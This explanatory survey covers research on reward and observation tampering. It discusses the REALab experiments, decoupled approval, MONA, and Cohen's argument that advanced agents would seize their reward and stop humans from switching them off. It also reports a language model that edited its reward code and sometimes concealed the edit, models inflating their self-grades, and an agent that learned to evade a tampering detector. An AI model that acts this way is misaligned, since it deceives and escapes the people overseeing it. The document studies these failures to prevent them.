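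*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a closely related problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, but the predicted footage doesn't show it. The report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

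Everitt and colleagues suggest that people could train the reward function to score the agent's internal states, and keep training it as those states change. A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why feedback may not be enough. They study agents trained to answer questions, and call an answer honest if it is the one the agent believes most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An agent can therefore earn reward either by reporting its own beliefs or by predicting the evaluator's guess.

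If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, any agent that maximises reward under all conditions will imitate the evaluator. Training may also produce an imitator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to judge computer code might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict an engineer's verdict. The two would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

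A reward function trained on people's judgments of camera footage could be ambiguous in the same way. It might learn to count either the real diamonds in the agent's model or whatever people would take for diamonds on camera. In the second case, it would count the taped pictures, and the agent would again have a reason to tamper.

The theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one capable agent over another, so methods that inspect an agent's internals might avoid it. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, even defining an honest answer may be difficult.

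*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for testing possible solutions with language models. In each, several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, and the task is to identify the cases in which all of them are positive only because of tampering. The overseers have a limited set of cases they understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the remaining cases, they know tampering sometimes happened but not in which ones.

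A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs perfectly still can't correct wrong beliefs, and the agent can form beliefs only from its history. Suppose someone taped a picture of a diamond to the camera before switching the agent on, and nothing the agent can do will reveal the trick. Its history will be the same as if the diamond were real, so better reasoning won't help. The 2017 results on decoupled feedback concern corrupted rewards, and Everitt and colleagues suggest returning to the question for corrupted observations.

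## Tampering by trained reinforcement learning agents

The results on editable rewards and falsified observations mostly concern what an ideal planner would do. Ordinary simulators can't show whether a trained agent would do the same, because they deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. To study tampering in trained agents, researchers first had to build environments where it was possible.

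### A reward stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulator with no reward channel. All feedback passes through registers, which are objects in a 3D room. The usual register is a pair of blocks, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To give a reward of 1, a supervising program places the second block 1 unit from where the first one originally stood. The agent then reads the distance, but it can also push, carry or throw the blocks.

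Moving the second block falsifies only the next reading, because the program puts the block back at the following step. If the agent moves the first block, the program keeps measuring from that block's old position, so every later reading is false. A shift of 50 units in the right direction makes a reward of 1 read as 51.

The simulator also calculates the true reward, which the agent never sees. This lets researchers measure two things separately:

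- **True return** is the total true reward, which shows how well the agent did the task.
- **Corruption** is the difference between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read.

An agent may have a low true return because it is incompetent or because it learned to tamper, and its corruption helps to distinguish the two. However, an agent that bumps into a block while exploring can cause the same corruption as one that crosses the room to fetch it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an agent's true return and corruption with those of a baseline agent.

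### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a training method meant to remove the incentive to tamper. This paper and the one that introduced REALab are now dated. They appeared two years before ChatGPT, and their agents were neural networks that learned from scratch to collect apples in a simulated room. The papers are still useful because they measured tampering directly and compared many kinds of agent on the same task.

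The method relies on approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Since the rating already covers the future, the agent tries to maximize only its next rating. It therefore has no reason to cross the room to reach a register, but moving one already within reach can still raise the next rating.

Decoupled approval addresses this remaining incentive. At each step:

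1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, and independently draws a second action k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, but asks the supervisor to rate k.
4. It reads the rating, which a may have corrupted.
5. It adjusts the probability of k according to the rating.

The 2017 theorem on decoupled feedback concerned information about other states, whereas here the feedback is about another action in the same state.

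Suppose the agent can gather an apple or push a block. Gathering the apple deserves a rating of 1, while pushing the block deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. If the agent asks for a rating of the action it takes, it reads 1 for gathering and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push.

Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it queries independently, with each equally likely to be gathering or pushing. When it queries the reward for gathering, it gets 1 or 11, depending on which action it took, for an average of 6. When it queries the reward for pushing, it gets 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The corruption raises both averages by 5, so gathering still averages 1 more than pushing, which is the true difference.

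The general proof uses the policy gradient, a standard rule for adjusting a policy. If δ(s, k) is the true rating, c is the corruption and π(k | s) is the probability of drawing k, the update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make k more likely. Because c depends on a and not on k, and the agent draws the two independently, the average update splits into two parts:

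E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is the sum of π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s)/π(k | s) over all k, which equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption, although individual updates are noisier. In ordinary approval learning, k and a are the same action, so the corruption can't be separated this way.

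The method needs a correction to work with Q-learning. As the policy changes during training, the agent is at times likely both to push and to ask about pushing. High readings then become associated with questions about pushing, although asking does not affect the corruption. Uesato and colleagues remove this association by making larger updates for actions the agent was unlikely to ask about. In 100 runs on a problem with the same numbers as the apple example, the corrected version favoured the right action for most of training in 98 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent without the correction.

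All of this assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", each of which specifically raises its own rating. For example, an assistant might send its user a message that praises sending such messages. The assumption doesn't hold exactly in REALab either, so the experiments also test whether the method can work without it.

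### Tampering rates in the apple room

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the written value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
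|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewarded through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Given the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Given the true reward, with the detector | 2% | 14.4 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
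| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of recorded behaviour | 8% | 14.0 |
| Imitation with corrections during practice | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent that received the true reward directly had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6 percent roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with the policy gradient matched that figure. The two imitation agents also learned from feedback that bypassed the registers. When their feedback went through registers, they earned only about half and a quarter as much, respectively, which Uesato and colleagues attribute largely to the design of the registers.

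The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until their route passed a register, and then grabbed it. Their short-sightedness accounts for most of the improvement over the standard agent, and decoupling accounts for the rest. In a second task, ordinary approval was enough to keep tampering to 1 percent of episodes, but the supervisor in that task had been trained to disapprove of tampering, while the supervisor in the main task ignored it.

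The detector was a neural network trained on episodes with and without tampering. Its estimate of the probability of tampering reduced the agent's reward, and an estimate above 50 percent ended the episode. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being cut off. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside a method that doesn't reinforce the tampering the detector misses.

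These figures are averages over only two training runs per agent. The standard agents' tampering rates varied by 20 percentage points between runs, so the difference between 78 and 84 percent means little. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. A human supervisor couldn't give that many ratings, and might find it harder to judge actions whose results never appear.

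### Approval that looks ahead

Google DeepMind researchers returned to short-sighted training with *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of its total future reward, a MONA agent maximizes

reward for this step + approval of this step,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA rates the action the agent actually takes.

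MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to obtain the reward, such as blocking a camera now to cheat later. Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, because no path in the diagram leads from those to the quantity it maximizes. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

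They tested this in a small grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push in both. Before step penalties, the observed reward for this is 2 instead of 1. The intended reward is 0, because the second box counts as −1.

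An ordinary agent learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Both results held for an exact planning method and for a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. Farquhar and colleagues also started the neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed that behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, which suggests that MONA can remove tampering an agent has already learned as well as prevent the agent from learning it.

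The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task correctly, with varying amounts of random error added. The less accurate the approval was, the further ahead the agent needed to plan to do the task. Planning further ahead also made the agent more likely to block the camera, but even with large errors there was a planning horizon at which it usually did the task without tampering. In practice, designers would find it hard to choose this horizon because they wouldn't know how many steps a successful hack takes.

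The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a language model that rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. An ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and MONA prevented this. But the hints returned when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, because the hints influenced the copy too.

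MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and experts at first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The method can still improve on an expert. If the approval equals the long-term value of continuing as the expert would, the resulting policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert's. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

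MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The ordinary approval agents in REALab also looked only one step ahead, and they still grabbed any register they happened to pass. A designer using MONA therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

### A button that satisfies every need

In REALab and the camera grid, tampering earned more observed reward than doing the task. In November 2026, Metoyer reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving* on agents that failed when given a tampering action, even though doing the task still earned more reward.

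The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid, within 640 steps. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they received an internal reward modelled on drives such as hunger. It had three needs, which the agent relieved by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew at every step. The total drive was

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

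and the internal reward at each step was the amount by which D fell. Added up over an episode, this is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it can never exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a free button that set all three needs to zero. This is input tampering in the terminology of Everitt and colleagues (2021). The first press gives a reward of up to 0.75. After that, the agent loses reward as the needs grow, and another press only restores what it has lost. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the agent loses about 0.012 over ten steps.

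The best plan is therefore to press once or twice and also reach the goal, which gives a reward of almost 1 if the agent is quick. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, such a plan had a discounted return of at least 1.46, while an agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75.

The trained agents did not find this plan. Metoyer trained them using PPO at two rates of need growth, with and without normalisation, a common step that rescales the learning signal in each batch. The table shows how many of the 20 runs per setting solved the task. The last two columns give the median share of steps spent on the button action near the end of training.

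| Need growth per step, normalisation | Solved, no button | Solved, button | Presses, action does nothing | Presses, button works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 20 | 1 | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| 1/160, off | 20 | 0 | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| 1/40, on | 11 | 1 | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| 1/40, off | 20 | 0 | 1.9% | 18.9% |

Agents with the button picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. In a second task, none of 20 runs succeeded with the button, and all 20 did without it. With the button, agents did worse when they received the internal reward than when they didn't. In the main task with normalisation on, agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal solved it in 11 of 20 runs.

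A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), investigated whether an internal reward chosen for its usefulness would resist the button better. An evolutionary search tried 120 combinations of settings for four needs and selected one that helped agents learn two tasks. The chosen reward also helped on a third task that the search hadn't used. None of the search environments had a button.

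When Metoyer added one to the task with the key and door, the number of runs that solved it fell from 20 to 4 out of 20, and the average success rate over all of training fell from 83 to 14 percent. Agents with no internal reward averaged 29 percent, though Metoyer measured them with different random seeds. The search couldn't select against this weakness because it never appeared in the search's environments.

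### Whether the agents were wireheading

Metoyer describes the first study's agents as wireheading, which is correct by a literal definition because each press acts directly on the reward signal. But the best plan also includes one or two presses, so pressing alone doesn't distinguish the agents that failed from those that succeeded.

The word also suggests an agent that pursues the signal instead of its task, like Olds's rat on the runway. The evidence that the trained agents did this is weaker. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the button on 14.3 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when needs grew slowly and more often when needs grew fast. In the follow-up, they pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps near the end of training.

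Besides chance, another reasonable baseline is how often other trained agents chose the same action when it did nothing. In three of the four settings in the first study, agents pressed a working button far more often than that. The button therefore affected their behaviour, but their choices remained close to random overall. Metoyer suggests a more cautious description, in which PPO fails to learn the task, its behaviour stays unfocused, and the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

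The follow-up labelled a result "wireheading-like" if success fell clearly below that of agents without an internal reward and the agents pressed more than once per episode. The results met both conditions, but the second is easy to meet, since an agent acting at random would press about 91 times in a full episode. Metoyer therefore treats the drop in success, not the label, as the main evidence.

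Most of the agents in the first study also never learned the task, so they could not have abandoned it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to get there. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already presses often enough to collect nearly all the internal reward. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer tried only one learning algorithm and varied few of its settings. The untested settings include one that encourages varied behaviour, which could matter for agents that act almost at random.

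These results show that analyzing an agent's incentives is not enough to predict what it will learn to do. The reward gave the agent no reason to give up the task, but training still failed to produce an agent that did the task.

In the first study, a small penalty of 0.1 per press solved the problem. All 20 runs succeeded, compared with 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and that only about 3 runs would succeed. The penalty was easy to apply because the designer knew exactly which action was the tampering. In REALab, where an agent could move the blocks in many ways, the penalty depended on a detector, and the agent learned to get around it.

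## The argument that capable learners will take over their reward

The agents in REALab learned to tamper, while Metoyer's agents did not learn the plan that would have earned the most reward. Neither result shows what a far more capable agent would do. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that, under six assumptions, such an agent would probably seize control of its reward and then stop people from taking it back. Alex Turner and other researchers dispute one of the argument's premises, that training produces agents that pursue reward.

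### The box and the camera

To set aside the usual difficulty of choosing a good reward, suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a share of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent is not told how the world works, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

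Two explanations fit everything it has experienced:

- **The box model:** the reward equals the number the box displays.
- **The camera model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's program than the camera is.

The number on the box and the number the camera records have always matched when nothing was between the box and the camera, so the agent needs an experiment, rather than more of the same data, to distinguish the two models. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The box model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the computer treats whatever number the program reads as the reward. This refutes the box model, so an agent trying to maximize reward should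 now maximize the number the camera records.

This is input tampering, and a better choice of goal would not prevent it, because the box already measures the right thing. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen therefore objects to the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could have avoided the problem by thinking harder about the reward. Designers could have avoided the boat race problem that way.

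Any feedback that reaches the agent through a physical device raises the same ambiguity. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent earns reward when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

Designers might try to rule out the camera model by covering the lens during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. But they need some way to tell it, such as pressing a button, and the agent can then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data as well as the old. Each exception makes the camera model more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

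### The six assumptions

The agent's decision to run the test depends on the first four assumptions in the table, and the danger to people depends on the last two as well. The wording follows Cohen's account in the interview.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
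| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent whose designers made it pessimistic about untried plans |
| 3. It doesn't consider the box model far more plausible than the camera model from the start | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than any model of the computer that scores the game |
| 4. Experiments cost little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
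| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the world | An agent whose actions can't affect anything outside a sealed room |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one clear |

A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step, it has n steps left, and it gives the camera model a probability of p. Spending one step on the test costs it at most 0.6. If the camera model is right, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.6 at each remaining step. The test is therefore worth running if

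p · 0.4 · (n − 1) > 0.6.

With 1,000 steps left and p at one half, the left side is about 200, and even a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to justify experimenting. With five steps left and p at one in a billion, the left side is less than two billionths, so the agent should not experiment. The further ahead an agent plans, the stronger its initial bias towards the box model has to be to stop it from experimenting.

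Cohen doubts that a general-purpose agent would have such a bias. It has to understand cameras and computers anyway to work in the real world, so the camera model adds little complexity. The calculation also assumes that nobody removes the paper.

### From controlling the reward to securing it

After an agent covers its camera with a piece of paper showing a 1, people may notice, take the paper away and switch the agent off. If the agent cares about reward over a long period, its best plan therefore includes making sure they can't.

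In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish this work. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. Raising its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would be worth any amount of effort, because effort doesn't reduce its reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and by assumption 6 they would lose the competition for it.

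Cohen argues that if an agent only set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum, people would shut the agent down the next day. To keep receiving reward, the agent would also have to secure the computer.

Cohen also does not expect other AI systems to be reliable guards. If the guards also pursue reward, the most advanced agent can promise them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they have no reason to refuse.

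According to the same reasoning, an agent that can't yet overpower its operators has a reason to behave well. They would switch it off if they saw it tampering, so it gets more reward by doing its task. This makes the argument hard to test, because both its supporters and its critics would expect a far-sighted agent of moderate ability to behave well.

Each of Cohen's proposed remedies breaks one of the assumptions. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts, so it avoids plans that nobody has tried. Another design seals the agent in a room with the person who gives it reward and ends the episode before the door opens, so the agent has no incentive to influence what happens outside later.

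In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates at least a 39 percent chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that general AI arrives by 2070. This is what remains after subtracting deliberately optimistic guesses about the ways people might survive, which add up to 61 percent. Cohen assigns 48 points to people actively stopping dangerous systems, 3 to nobody running them carelessly, and 10 to every dangerous agent violating at least one of the argument's assumptions. The estimate therefore depends heavily on guesses about law and politics, and Cohen treats the technical argument as very likely to apply.

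### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the idea that a trained agent will want reward and look for its source. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default, because reward acts on an agent during training and the agent need not come to value it.

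In a policy gradient update, the reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the policy. A positive reward makes the action the agent has just taken, and the processing in the network that led to it, more likely in similar situations. An action the agent never takes contributes nothing to the update.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Suppose the robot has put away 1,000 pieces of trash and has never touched the button. Every update has strengthened the steps of recognising trash, picking it up and dropping it in the can, and none has strengthened pressing the button. The robot then works out that the button controls its training. If it pressed the button, it would train itself to press the button more and put away less trash. That is a bad result by its current aims, so it leaves the button alone.

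The robot reasons like the TI-considering agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid, which judges changes to itself by its current reward function. But the robot's aims are whatever training happened to strengthen, rather than a function that someone wrote down.

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner compares this to a rule that would eventually send a person across the world to take cocaine because the drug is highly rewarding. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents.

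In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a predictive model. Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things. Turner also accepts that if the robot presses the button by chance early in training, it will become more likely to press it again, and proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

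Part of the case was that an agent learns about its task before it learns about reward, so at first it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner no longer makes this argument about language models, which learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

### When training or planning reaches tampering

Agents sometimes discover tampering during training, as the standard agents in REALab did, but this doesn't refute Turner's view. If these agents came across the register blocks while exploring, and the false readings reinforced moving them, the agents would carry the blocks around whether they were pursuing reward or had only acquired a habit.

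Metoyer's agents also discovered their button, but they didn't become focused on anything. In the follow-up study, Metoyer measured how random the agents' choices were. Near the end of training, randomness was 1.52 with the button and 0.39 without it, on a scale where choosing every action equally often gives 1.95. Access to tampering therefore doesn't reliably make an agent competent at pursuing reward.

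Planning agents are a more serious problem for Turner's view. A planner that represents reward explicitly predicts the total reward of each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest total. If its model predicts a high reward for tampering, it can choose to tamper without ever having been reinforced for it. The agent in *AIXIjs* went straight to a tile that would inflate its reward, though it had never stood there. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, but doubts that any system trained by reinforcement learning resembles it.

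It is unsettled how many real algorithms are like planners in this respect. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

The distinction between planners and model-free agents may also be less sharp than it looks. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that researchers can extract this model from the agent's policy. A capable agent trained with PPO could therefore know a lot about what tampering would do, though the theorem doesn't establish what goals the agent has.

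### Selection for whatever scores well

Turner argues that training needn't produce an agent that pursues reward, even though it favours policies that earn more reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all score equally well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many as possible.

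Cohen considers evolution a poor guide to how learning algorithms behave. Evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people have actually led, which is why people have not yet adapted to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a predictive model can also train a policy on imagined situations, including ones in which an old shortcut to reward no longer works. This weakens Turner's argument about unexplored actions. If the imagined situations include tampering and the model predicts a high reward for it, training can reinforce tampering that the agent has never tried in the real world.

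Cohen's essay adds an example in which an agent has to pay attention to reward. The agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first rounds of each game to find out what raises the score and the remaining rounds to raise it. Cohen describes this as deliberately optimizing reward, and expects an agent that has found the strategy useful in games to consider it elsewhere.

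The example shows that a versatile agent must use reward as information, but not that it would want a high score obtained by any means. A person trying a new game also looks for what raises the score, but usually doesn't want to raise it by editing the console's memory. Turner does concede to Cohen that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, while both strengthen any thinking about reward.

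Selection can also cause trouble without producing an agent that values reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase total reward after the penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around.

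### What the agent does with what it knows

Both sides expect a capable agent to understand where its reward comes from, but they disagree about whether that would change what the agent pursues.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggests that part of the dispute is about wording. An agent that believes reward comes from winning at chess can equally be described as an agent that simply wants to win at chess. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot is enormously biased towards one model of its reward, so assumption 3 fails.

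But the two descriptions imply different behavior when new evidence shows that the agent's belief about the source of reward is false. After the test with the paper, an agent that wants reward gives up the box model and starts acting on the camera. A robot that wants trash in the can learns the same fact about the camera but keeps collecting trash. It also had no reason to run the test, except perhaps to understand its own training.

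Cohen expects capable agents to hold their aims less firmly than this, because Cohen expects such certainty to limit what an agent can do. Suppose an agent learns to go right in a game that always places a star at the right-hand edge. If the star then moves to the left, an agent certain that its goal is on the right keeps failing, while one that tries both directions and watches its reward soon succeeds. The argument is strongest for agents that go on receiving reward after their initial training, because an agent that no longer receives reward can't use it to correct its aims.

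Even if Turner is right, an agent might still tamper. Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote to Turner's essay that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The robot would then be tampering with its reward function despite having no interest in reward, and this could bring it into the same conflict with people.

The formal models of agents that maximize observed reward show what such an agent would do, but not whether training produces one. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent and the standard agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds choose the action with the highest expected reward by definition. Causal influence diagrams have the same limit, because a trained agent may have no interest in the effects they identify.

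### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views lead to different predictions about agents that understand their reward process, so researchers could test them by changing what such an agent knows or can do.

| Test | An agent that pursues reward | An agent that pursues its task |
|---|---|---|
| Offer reward without the task, or the task without reward | Takes the reward | Does the task |
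| Reveal a way to tamper that it has never tried, and don't train it further | Tampers if it expects to get away with it | Carries on, or tampers only to protect its aims |
| Give it a cheap way to find out whether reward follows the box or the camera | Runs the test and acts on the result | Has little reason to run it |
| Let it know that it will receive no more reward | Stops, or looks for another source | Carries on |

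The agent must not have earned reward for tampering before, which rules out the agents in REALab and those with Metoyer's button. It must also understand what tampering would achieve, or its restraint will show only that it didn't know. An agent that continues without reward may be acting from habit, so researchers would also have to repeat the tests in situations unlike its training.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent pursues reward if the agent suspects a test, since a reward-seeking agent could then do its task to avoid being switched off. A more direct method would be to find the agent's internal estimate of future reward, change it while leaving its beliefs about the task alone, and see whether its choices change. If they don't, the estimate doesn't drive them.

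## Tampering with reward by language models

A language model with access to a computer can open the file that scores its work, understand it and change it, whereas the agents in REALab had to move the register blocks to learn what the blocks did.

Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where a program passes if it gives the right answers to a set of tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark that leaves two ways to cheat open. A model can write the expected answers directly into its program, which exploits weak tests but leaves them intact, or it can edit the test files, which is tampering. During training, the test result is the model's reward. After training, a model usually receives a score but no reward, so for finished models "tampering" here means interfering with whatever produces the score.

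### From flattery to reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns minor ways of gaming its reward will go on to tamper with the reward itself. They trained a model, now several generations old, on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward by flattering the user in early tasks, and by editing a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete in later ones.

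They then gave the model a task on which it had not trained, where it could access and edit what looked like the code that computed its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in 7 of the 45 it also took steps to conceal the change. A control model that had not gone through the sequence never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

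Denison and colleagues also retrained the model not to game the early tasks. This made tampering with the reward code less common but did not eliminate it.

The edits look like reward function tampering, but the edited files were not used in any real training, so the model's reward never changed. The model had already been rewarded for falsifying a checklist, and it attempted to tamper at a low rate. The experiment doesn't establish whether it was pursuing reward or had learned a general habit of editing records of its own success.

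### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods use a model's judgment of its own answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, asked what happens when that judgment becomes the reward. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Score from outside |
| Honest | Yes | Score from outside, whatever grade the model gives |
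| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade, from 0 to 1 |

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade counts.

The ideal policy in the selfgrade condition always gives itself a 1, as a short proof shows. Suppose manipulating the grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. After either choice, the agent can manipulate at every later step, so the most it can earn later is the same. Manipulating now is therefore worth at least 1 − r more, however much the agent discounts later rewards. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8.

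Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was its overlap with a reference summary, and the paper treats that score as accuracy.

The effect was largest on summaries. In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20.

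The reward caused only part of the grade inflation. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition, but the gap was still about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, because the models were overconfident about their summaries. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the honest condition was close to zero or negative. Rewarding high grades raised the gap on film reviews to about 0.20.

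Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But the reward in this condition did not directly favor either correct or incorrect answers, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral kept a skill it already had.

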